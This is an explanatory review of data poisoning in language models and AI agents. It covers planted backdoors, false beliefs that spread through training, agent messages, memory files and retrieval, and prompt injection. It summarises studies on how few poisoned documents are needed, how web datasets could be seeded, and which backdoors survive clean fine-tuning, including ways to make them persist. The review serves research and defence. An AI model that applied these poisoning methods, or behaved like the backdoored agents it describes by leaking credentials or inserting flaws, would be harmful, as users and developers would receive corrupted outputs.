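# Data poisoning and the spread of corrupted beliefs between AI systems

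## What it means for a bad input to spread from one AI system to another

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on text gathered mostly from the web, and once in use it also responds to text from people, web pages and other programs. Both the training text and this later input can contain falsehoods, including ones planted on purpose. Data poisoning means placing false or malicious examples in a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Security researchers have studied it since about 2006. The subject has widened because AI systems now use one another's output as input, so a falsehood that enters one system can reach another that no attacker has tampered with. This can happen when models write training text for other models, when agents exchange messages, or when assistants search web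 pages that other assistants helped write.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, describe a case in which paid services filled the web with articles promoting a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants later recommended it as a top choice. A false claim like this can reach an assistant through its training, through a message that arrives while it is working, or through a stored document that it looks up. The route determines how long the claim lasts and which systems receive it next.

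### Training changes the weights

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and training sets them. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, give the standard account. Training looks for the weights Θ that make this sum as small as possible:

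L(F(x₁; Θ), z₁) + L(F(x₂; Θ), z₂) + … + L(F(xₙ; Θ), zₙ)

Here x₁ is the first training input, z₁ its correct answer, F(x₁; Θ) the network's answer, and L a measure of the distance between the two answers. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the correct answer is the word that came next in the original. The training program works through the examples in small batches and, after each batch, shifts the weights slightly to reduce L.

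Every example contributes one term to the sum, and the formula does not distinguish false sentences from true ones. Each time the model trains on a wristband article, it becomes slightly more likely to continue a sentence about good wristbands with the invented product name. This can happen during pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict web text. It can also happen during post-training, the later stages that make a model helpful and safe. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset.

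When training stops, the weights stay fixed, and every copy of the model has the same ones. The effect of the sentence about the wristband is spread across many weights that also serve other purposes, so nobody can delete it like a line in a document. It reaches a second system when people reuse the model. Some download the weights and fine-tune them for their own tasks. Others use the model to produce synthetic data, which is training text written by a model instead of by people. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, and the student may also learn the claim about the wristband.

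An attacker can rarely edit a company's training data directly but can often add to it, as Biggio, Nelson and Laskov noted in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). The web makes this easy. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a campaign, begun in January 2026, that asks website owners to hide links to faulty computer code in their pages, where the programs that collect training text will find them. Its organisers want to damage AI models in general. Landymore leaves open how many sites will take part and whether AI companies can simply filter out the material.

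### A message changes only the context

A trained model's weights do not change when someone asks it a question. Its answer depends on those weights and on the context, which is the text the model is given, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or messages that have come in. The context has a limited length and disappears when the session ends, so a false sentence in it can distort every later answer in that session without affecting the next one.

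That would make messages a poor carrier if models only answered questions, but many now work as agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as files, search and messages. Suppose an agent comparing fitness devices tells a second agent that the wristband leads its class. The second agent then has the sentence in its context and may repeat it to a third. Each transfer from one system to the next is a hop. No model's weights have changed, and the chain ends if the second agent's session closes before it saves or sends anything.

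The wristband sentence misleads the agent because the agent takes it for a fact and plans accordingly, but an agent can also mistake text for a command. Prompt injection is text in a message or document that a model wrongly treats as an instruction from its user, such as a line on a shop's page telling any AI reader to rank the wristband first. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, trace this weakness to how agents assemble their context. The developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's web page arrive as a single stream of text, and the model has no reliable way to tell which parts carry authority.

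Xu and colleagues treat the manipulation of evidence as a separate problem because it works even on an agent that follows its instructions perfectly. The distinction matters for defence because a filter that searches for hidden commands would miss the wristband sentence, which contains none. Both failures can do more harm when the agent has tools, since an agent with access to a payment account can order the wristband as well as praise it.

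### Memory files and web pages outlast the session

Developers give agents persistent memory so that the agents don't have to start every job from nothing. An agent writes files or records in one session and reads them in later ones. Retrieval searches larger collections for documents or web pages that match a question and places them in the context before the model answers. Both methods bring old text into a new context without changing the model's weights.

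An agent that has accepted the wristband claim may write it into its memory file. Weeks later, in a session with no trace of the original advertisement, the agent reads its own note and treats the claim as settled. Xu and colleagues describe this as a passing interaction becoming a durable compromise. They attribute it to memory stores that lack controls over where an entry came from, what it can reach and how to revoke it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, describes a similar threat model from the security group Forcepoint X-Labs, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a stored "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later in unrelated tasks.

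A private memory file usually affects only one agent, while a web page can affect anyone who searches. If the agent publishes a buying guide that names the wristband, the guide joins the original advertisements in the search results, and the next assistant finds what looks like independent support, even if the two agents never exchange a message. The guide may also end up in a later model's training data, and the falsehood then becomes part of that model's weights.

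It is not always clear which route a falsehood took in a real case. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes groups that post invented stories on the forum site Reddit for AI systems to pick up. The search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary once stated, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary normally draws on pages the query has just returned, so retrieval is the likelier explanation, but the false answer alone does not rule out training.

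### Planted behaviours, false beliefs and instructions that copy themselves

Poisoning doesn't always produce a visibly false statement. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, divides attacks into those that make a model worse at everything, those that cause errors on a few chosen inputs, and backdoors. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. A shopping assistant with a backdoor might give sound advice to nearly everyone and name the wristband only when a question contains one odd word.

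Gu and colleagues set two conditions for a successful backdoor. The model must do as well as an honestly trained one on the tests its user runs, and it must give different answers when the trigger is present. The first condition makes a backdoor hard to find, since a user who does not know the trigger has no reason to test for it.

Unlike a backdoor, a false belief needs no trigger. "Belief" here means what a system asserts or acts on when asked, and implies nothing about inner experience. An assistant that believes in the wristband will recommend it to anyone who asks. This makes the false belief easier to notice than a backdoor, but also gives it many more chances to spread.

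*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads by getting each agent that adopts it to pass it on. The wristband sentence contains no request to pass it on, so it spreads only when an agent happens to find it worth repeating.

Researchers measure all of this by counting outputs. For a backdoor they report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the planted behaviour appears. The figure needs a comparison with a clean model, because a clean model will sometimes give the attacker's preferred answer by accident. For a belief held across a group, Yu and colleagues have every agent state in each round whether it accepts the claim, rejects it or is uncertain. The acceptance rate is then

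R(t) = honest agents that accept the claim in round t ÷ all honest agents

The count excludes agents instructed to promote the claim, since they accept it by design. In a group of ten with two promoters, if six of the other eight accept the claim, the rate is 75%. "Honest" means only that an agent was not instructed to promote the claim; an honest agent can still be wrong and pass the error on. The measure records what an agent reports, which may differ from what it does. An agent could answer "uncertain" and still copy the claim into a document that others read.

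### Deliberate poison and honest mistakes

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US government's standards institute, NIST, covers deliberate attacks and excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. That boundary is reasonable for a security taxonomy, but honest mistakes spread in the same way as planted claims. If a reviewer misread a press release and wrote up the wristband in good faith, the review would enter training, messages and memory exactly as the paid articles did. Even when someone plants a claim to deceive, the agents that repeat it usually do so without any intent to deceive, because they have no instruction to mislead anyone. Agents also make errors of their own. Xu and colleagues point out that a small early error becomes part of the record that later steps rely on, so mistakes compound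 over a long task.

A deliberate attacker can choose the wording, place and timing of a bad input, which can make it much more harmful than an accidental error. Biggio and colleagues used 100 examples to train a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, to distinguish between pairs of handwritten digits. They added one digit with the wrong label, then adjusted its pixels step by step to do the most harm. In the runs they show, that single example raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, significantly more than a random mislabelling did. These results are close to a worst case, because the attacker had full knowledge of the training data and the training set was tiny. Still, the harm from accidental errors is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with the same number of examples.

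### From spam filters to language models

Cinà and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, in computer security, and email filters soon provided a clear example. SpamBayes, a popular filter, learned a score for each word from the mail its users received. If a word occurs in a share s of spam and a share h of legitimate mail, its raw score is s ÷ (s + h). A word found in 1% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail scores about 0.05, which strongly suggests legitimate mail. If an attacker sends 100 spam messages containing that word to someone whose filter has learned from 1,000 spam messages, the word's share of spam rises to 10% and its score to 0.33. The filter is then more likely to mistake legitimate mail containing the word for spam.

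In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned a spam filter's training data with emails containing whole dictionaries of ordinary words, as described in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. On a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails were enough to make the filter useless. That figure of 1% understates how much text the attack added, because the emails were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail combined. Poisoning also affected a consumer product in 2016, when Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations with the public, picked up offensive statements from them.

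Backdoors first appeared in image classifiers in 2017. Gu and colleagues trained a network to recognise American street signs, but to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a small sticker on it. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point. After they retrained the network on Swedish signs, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average, so the backdoor had passed into a model built for a different task.

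Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, applied the same idea to language models. They altered the weights of BERT, a language model that developers commonly downloaded and fine-tuned. They then fine-tuned it as an unsuspecting user would, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The triggers were rare letter combinations, which seldom appear in fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning seldom overwrites their effect. With a trigger present, the poisoned model labelled every negative review positive, while a clean model mislabelled 4.2% of them. On ordinary reviews, the poisoned model was 93.1% accurate and the clean model 92.9%. BERT only sorted text into categories in that experiment. The models that now write text learn from vastly larger collections, yet Anand reports in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (2026) that fewer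 than 300 poisoned files can mislead one.

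## How poisoned documents enter a model during training

A few hundred poisoned files can change a model only if they reach its training set. Attackers can get them there in several ways through the web pages that developers copy.

### Expired websites, edited articles and comments

Some image collections used for training are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose what its addresses return. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in popular collections. They bought several expired names to see whether anyone still used these lists, and counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned,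 though their server returned only an error message. In a private test, they replaced 1,000 images in a collection of 400 million, and the model trained on it mislabelled the targeted picture 60% of the time.

Wikipedia, which many language models train on, had a different weakness. Developers use copies of the whole encyclopedia, which its operators make twice a month. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before they do keeps it permanently. The operators copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have estimated when to edit each one. Carlini and colleagues calculated that malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles could have reached a copy, though limits on accounts would probably have kept an attacker from reaching that figure. They made no edits themselves. They also searched two image collections for signs that someone had already exploited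 expired names, and found none. The maintainers of six of the ten collections they had warned then published digital fingerprints of the original files, which expose any later change.

Neither method reaches most of the web, which supplies the bulk of a language model's training text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined whether comments under other people's articles could. They took nearly 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted test comments into stored copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the text extraction and filters of an openly documented model project. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in the training set is the product of three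 shares:

0.034 (pages with comments) × 0.719 (comments that survive text extraction) × 0.055 (pages that pass the filters) ≈ 0.0013

About one attempt in 750 (0.13%) would land a comment. An attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to land 250 comments, which automated posting software could manage. The number of attempts needed may be higher, because some sites block automated posting in ways that a stored page does not reveal. Advertisements failed as a route because the archive saves each page before its advertisements load.

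Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims. A falsehood in normal prose is therefore more likely to reach the model than the strange-looking text that many poisoning experiments use.

### 250 documents at every model size

Earlier studies of pretraining poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Because larger models train on more text, this implied that they were harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in the largest pretraining poisoning experiment at the time.

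The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). At each size, they trained models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that makes efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model size and data. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the training data, and ran each setup three times with different random settings, for a total of 72 models.

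The poisoned documents planted a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a stretch of random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions.

Their measure was perplexity, which expresses how hard a text is to predict. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

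perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Ordinary prose scores low and random tokens score very high. Each model continued 300 passages both with and without the trigger. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase large enough to make the damage to the text noticeable.

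With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model read 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens, which puts the poisoned share at

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, about 22 times their share for the largest model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, the older figure, the largest model would have required about 155,000 such documents.

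A likely reason is that ordinary documents never contain the trigger, so the model can't learn a different response to it from them, however many there are. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution of the poison by clean data.

The pattern held for other behaviours. The team took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. The team also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000, and the same was true for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

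These results fall well short of showing that 250 web pages could take over a current assistant. The pretraining runs stopped before realistic post-training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the largest model was much smaller than the leading models, and that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data. The estimate of 190,000 comment attempts is also optimistic for the attacker, because it treats a page with one comment of under 40 words as equal to a poisoned document of 1,680 tokens.

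### Complicated behaviours need more documents

Later experiments support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not that 250 is a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden tool calls in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90%, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues, so this is a weaker test of whether the share of poisoned data matters.

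A more complicated trigger also raises the number of samples needed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) examines triggers made of up to ten strings that must all appear in the input, so the model has to learn to ignore inputs containing only some of them. Even after 10,000 training samples, some runs with nine strings and most runs with ten missed the success threshold.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining could make a working agent issue a command of the attacker's choice. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean post-training to teach them to operate a computer through typed commands. The agent had 32 attempts at each task, and the attack counted as a success if any attempt contained the command, which is a generous measure.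 With a rare string as the trigger and 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 10.5% of tasks. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish, it succeeded on 1.4%.

A trigger made of ordinary text, which could appear in the user's own request, worked far better. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, it succeeded on 92.7% of tasks in the largest model and 13.1% in the smallest. All these models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. Attacks that pass on a trait through text that never mentions it may depend on the share rather than the number.

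The form of the poisoned documents also mattered. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the planted rule as fact in ordinary prose. Sample conversations in which an assistant followed the rule produced only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training overwrites a copied pattern of response more easily than something the model has learned as a fact about the world. If they are right, a backdoor can survive post-training because it depends on a false belief the model has learned.

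### False facts compete with true ones

For most false statements about the world, the training data also contains true statements that contradict them. A model trained on the claim that Berlin is the capital of France is also trained on far more statements that the capital is Paris. Each true statement moves the weights back toward the correct answer, so the ratio of false to true statements should matter as well as the number of false ones.

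*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) varied the ratio of false to true statements. It continued the training of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text that consisted entirely of true and false versions of 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer in 5–9% of cases. An even split raised this to 27–33%, and 90% or more false statements raised it above 55%. The proportion of false statements is measured among statements about a particular fact, so a false claim could dominate the few pages on an obscure subject while making up a negligible part of the web.

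It is less clear whether well-known facts are harder to corrupt than obscure ones. In the same experiment, beliefs about common and concrete facts shifted more than beliefs about specialised ones. Research on image classifiers suggests the opposite. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that pictures a clean model classified reliably throughout its training were harder to poison. Attacks on some of these pictures succeeded only 47% of the time, compared with 94% for pictures the model had been unsure about.

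A claim should behave more like a trigger when the training data contains no competing claims, as with the specifications of a wristband that does not exist. Opinions about brands are an intermediate case, since the web has no settled answer on whether Citroën is better than Renault. Graf and colleagues planted such opinions in the pretraining data of small models. In a model with 65 million parameters, poison at 0.01% of tokens raised the preference for the favoured brand by 9.5 percentage points. In a model with 709 million, poison at 0.001% raised it by 11.1 points. The shares differ tenfold, but the larger model was trained on about eleven times as much text, so each model was trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens. The number of poisoned tokens again predicts the effect better than their share of the data. Most of the effect in the larger model disappeared after fine-tuning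 on clean data.

Changing a model's answers about an established fact appears to take more text. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that it usually takes 2,000 to 10,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and more for implausible claims.

A model that reliably states a falsehood may still seldom act on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements about countries' capitals, using 1,000 statements per fact. In direct tests, the models preferred the planted wrong capital 95.8–100% of the time. The researchers then used the same models in a guessing game, where a fixed program had to pick a country's capital from eight cards using only a model's answers to seven questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The program chose the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage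 points more often than with models trained on true statements.

Counting only the planted answers would also miss some of the damage in the game. When Gemma-2-9B gave the answers, the program reached the planted capital 10.3 points more often, but its overall accuracy fell by 26.4 points. If the answers partly fitted the true capital and partly the false one, the program could end up at a third city.

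Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. They trained a model on text that included 100 passages from the posts, under 2% of the total. Afterward, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires contained the claim of arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The answers often repeated the claim without the figure of 183, so a check for the number alone would have missed the falsehood.

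### False medical articles

False medical claims must compete with the large body of genuine research in training collections. Alber and colleagues tested such claims in a simulated attack on The Pile, a common training collection that includes papers from the medical database PubMed, and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that when they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, the model produced 4.8% more harmful content. This took 2,000 articles, eight times the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the medical poison shifted the model's answers modestly, while the gibberish poison took over its output completely.

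A modest shift can still matter in medicine, especially if nobody notices it. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports that the poisoned models scored as well as before on standard language tests, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would have had no warning. NYU Langone, the medical centre where members of the team work, describes how false articles could enter a collection through page code that human visitors never see. One invented example was a study of whether it is safe to open the skull without anaesthesia.

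Alber and colleagues also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The checker screens the model's answers but does not change the poisoned weights.

### The 2026 campaigns and live search

Activists began organised attempts to poison AI systems in 2026. Landymore cites an insider's claim that the organisers of Poison Fountain, a campaign that spreads faulty computer code, work for major US AI companies. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning formed in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews. Its members exploit the value AI developers place on first-person accounts by real people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage. The posts can also mislead people who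 read them.

The 250-document result is only limited evidence that these campaigns would work. Faulty code without a trigger competes with enormous quantities of working code, so a small fixed number of bad files is unlikely to make a model worse at programming. An invented story about a famous person likewise competes with true reports, although planted claims survived rewriting much better than gibberish in the tests by Graf and colleagues.

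The visible effects so far are in answers built from live search. A search assistant can repeat a post soon after it appears, without being trained on it, as probably happened with DuckDuckGo's rabies story. *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How to fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit?"; Antipov, 2026) reports research in which comments by ordinary users misled AI search. The problem predates the campaigns. Tian and Rizoiu report that Amazon opened an inquiry in November 2020 after its Alexa assistant gave antisemitic answers drawn from misleading websites.

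Repeating a question with search switched off helps to show whether a false answer came from search or from training. If the false answer disappears, it probably came from a page the assistant had just retrieved. If it remains, the claim may be in the weights, and comparing the answer with that of a model trained before the claim first appeared can rule out a coincidental guess. Removing the page or dropping it from the search results can correct an error from search within days, but an error in the weights lasts until the developers retrain or replace the model.

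## What further training does to a planted behaviour or false belief

Most of the data used in post-training, and in any later fine-tuning by other developers, contains no poison. A planted behaviour must survive all of this training to do harm. In experiments, the effect of further training has ranged from removing the behaviour completely to barely changing it.

### Why clean examples can leave a backdoor in place

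Suppose that a share q of the training examples contain the trigger. The average loss then splits into two parts:

L(Θ) = (1 − q) × C(Θ) + q × T(Θ)

C is the average loss on inputs without the trigger, and T is the average loss on inputs with it. In a poisoned dataset, q is above zero and the triggered examples contain the attacker's answer, so training teaches the model that answer. In a clean dataset, q is zero, so the second term disappears and the loss is the same whether the model would respond to the trigger normally or with gibberish. A developer who knew the trigger could add it to some examples with correct answers so that training acted on the backdoor directly, but ordinary developers don't know the trigger.

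Clean training can still affect the backdoor by accident, because both behaviours depend on the same weights. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of a single training step. Let B be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably gives the attacker's answer to a triggered input. Then

new B ≈ old B − η × (b · c)

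Here c is the gradient of the loss on clean examples, b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, and η is the step size. Each gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The dot means multiplying the two numbers for each weight and adding up the products.

In a model with two weights, a training step with clean gradient c = (2, 0) and step size 0.01 lowers the first weight by 0.02 and leaves the second unchanged. If the backdoor depends only on the second weight, the gradient b of the backdoor loss B might be (0, 3). The dot product of c and b is then zero, so the step leaves the backdoor unchanged. If the backdoor also depends a little on the first weight, b might be (−0.5, 3). The dot product is then −1, so B rises by 0.01 and the backdoor becomes slightly weaker. A positive dot product would make it stronger.

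Rare triggers tend towards the first case, since clean text seldom involves the weights that represent them. A well-hidden backdoor also leaves the model's ordinary answers intact, so the clean gradient on familiar tasks is small from the start. However, Zhan and colleagues found that the product was slightly negative in three coding models before clean training began, which means ordinary fine-tuning pushed against the backdoor. A likely reason is that a triggered input differs from a normal one by only a few characters, so training on the normal response partly carries over to the triggered input. The formula covers one small training step, and the gradients change over thousands of steps, so it cannot predict how much of a backdoor will remain at the end.

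### True statements can correct a false belief

Clean text can contain the exact sentence that a model with a false belief gets wrong. Suppose a model gives "Berlin" the probability p after the words "The capital of France is", and gives "Paris" the probability 1 − p. When it trains on the true sentence, its loss on the last word is −ln(1 − p), which is 2.3 if p is 0.9 and only 0.1 if p is 0.1. The network computes a score for each word and converts the scores into probabilities, and the gradient for the score of "Berlin" is p. The correction is therefore strongest when the model gives the falsehood a high probability, an effect that no clean example has on a backdoor.

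Direct contradiction can be effective, as an experiment by Churina and colleagues shows, although in that experiment falsehoods overwrote facts the models already knew. When every training statement was false, the change became visible after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Answers often stayed stable for a long time and then flipped abruptly.

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether later training could undo the false capitals they had planted. After further training on text that didn't mention the capitals, models still preferred the false answer on 121 to 146 of 165 prompts. Training on matched true statements suppressed that preference. A false belief that later data never mentions, such as the one about the invented wristband, can therefore survive further training, as a backdoor does.

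Even direct correction worked only partly, restoring the right answers about capitals but not the guessing-game choices that depended on them. A correction also has to address the misleading part of a claim. In the bushfire experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained some models on posts that gave the correct figure of 24 people but kept the misleading wording about arrests. Those models still generated the claim that police had arrested people for arson.

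### Safety training in the 2024 experiments

*Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024, drew wide attention to the possibility that safety training would fail to remove a backdoor. They fine-tuned models to insert security flaws into code when a trigger was present. They then applied reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely. A second model scored the answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The backdoors remained active, as Zhan and colleagues recount, and in one configuration the triggered flaws became slightly more frequent. Hubinger and colleagues considered both chance and improved coding ability as explanations for the increase. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were more likely to last in larger models.

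The poison in *Sleeper Agents* came from a separate fine-tuning stage with large amounts of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) questioned whether a real attacker would have that kind of access, and put the poison into pretraining instead. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. In post-training, the models first imitated examples of helpful and safe conversation, then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely.

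Three of the four attacks they tested had a measurable effect after both stages:

- **Gibberish.** With the trigger present, poisoned models wrote gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts.
- **Leaking the prompt.** Models with more than 1 billion parameters repeated more of their private instructions when they met the trigger than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
- **False beliefs.** Without any trigger, poisoned models leaned towards the planted answer in comparisons of products and of facts. The largest model wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California.
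- **Answering harmful requests.** The trigger did not make poisoned models measurably less safe than clean ones.

The failure of the last attack fits the gradient account. Safety training consists largely of harmful requests paired with safe replies, so its inputs are almost the same as the attack's, except that they lack the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their models were too weak to write coherent answers to such requests. The trigger still changed the output drastically, often into broken text, so post-training had not fully erased the association. The false beliefs probably lasted because the post-training conversations contained little about printer brands or the areas of American states.

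The gibberish attack remained effective with 0.001% of tokens poisoned, or 1 million of the 100 billion, and worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted at the same 0.001% rate mostly disappeared after clean fine-tuning. The two experiments used different models and amounts of text, but the contrast would make sense if clean data does less to counteract an unusual trigger than to counteract an opinion about a familiar brand.

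### Backdoors that faded and backdoors that lasted

Souly and colleagues took the model with the German backdoor and continued pretraining it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline depended on how many poisoned examples each affected batch had contained and how often such batches had occurred. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so an early decline may be a poor guide to what remains later. They compared only three ways of mixing in the poison, so they drew no general rule. They also did not test realistic safety training, which uses different data from pretraining and targets particular behaviours.

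Later studies fine-tuned backdoored models on specific tasks. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) gave small models a backdoor triggered by rare tokens, then trained them on clean film reviews. Zhan and colleagues took coding agents that sent a credentials file to an attacker when they met a certain comment in the code, and gave them 3,000 steps of clean training on software repair. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used thousands of clean examples to fine-tune agents that leaked user information while serving customers or browsing the web.

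| Study | Model or agent | Attack success rate, before and after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% → 70% |
| Cui and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% → 4% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% → 0% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Coding agent, 3 billion | 100% → 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Coding agent, 7 billion | 100% → 20% |
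| Zhan and colleagues | Coding agent, 30 billion | 100% → 7% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Customer-service agent | stayed above 90% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Web-browsing agent | stayed at 100% |

The amount of relevant clean data alone does not explain the difference. Only 70 of the customer-service agent's clean examples came from the airline tasks the researchers tested it on, and the rest were general examples of tool use, so little of its new training covered the situation in which it leaked data. But the web-browsing agent trained on a cleaned version of the poisoned dataset, and its backdoor also survived.

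The initial strength of the backdoor probably matters more. The web-browsing agent learned from about 11,000 poisoned examples and the coding agents from about 2,300. But the agents also did different jobs and trained on different clean data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of strength. Zhan and colleagues came closer to isolating it by making variants of one backdoored model and giving each the same clean fine-tuning. When they varied the strength of the backdoor and held the gradient product near zero, the attack success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest variants to up to 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, those with a higher gradient product generally kept more of the backdoor. These controls were approximate, because changing either the strength or the gradient product also shifts the other.

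An attacker who prepares a model with both properties in mind can therefore make a backdoor last longer. In the 7-billion-parameter coding agent, 74% of attacks still worked after clean fine-tuning when the model had been prepared this way, compared with 20% for the plain backdoor. The attacker needed only similar examples from the same kind of work, not the developer's training data.

Cui and colleagues also link persistence to the agreement between gradients, which they measured on a scale from −1 to 1. The backdoor that fell from 100% to 70% scored 0.20, and a variant that scored 0.60 stayed at 100%. In the formula above, a positive product means that further training strengthens the backdoor. Their score can be positive even when that product is negative, because it uses gradients with respect to the outputs of the network's last layer instead of the network's weights.

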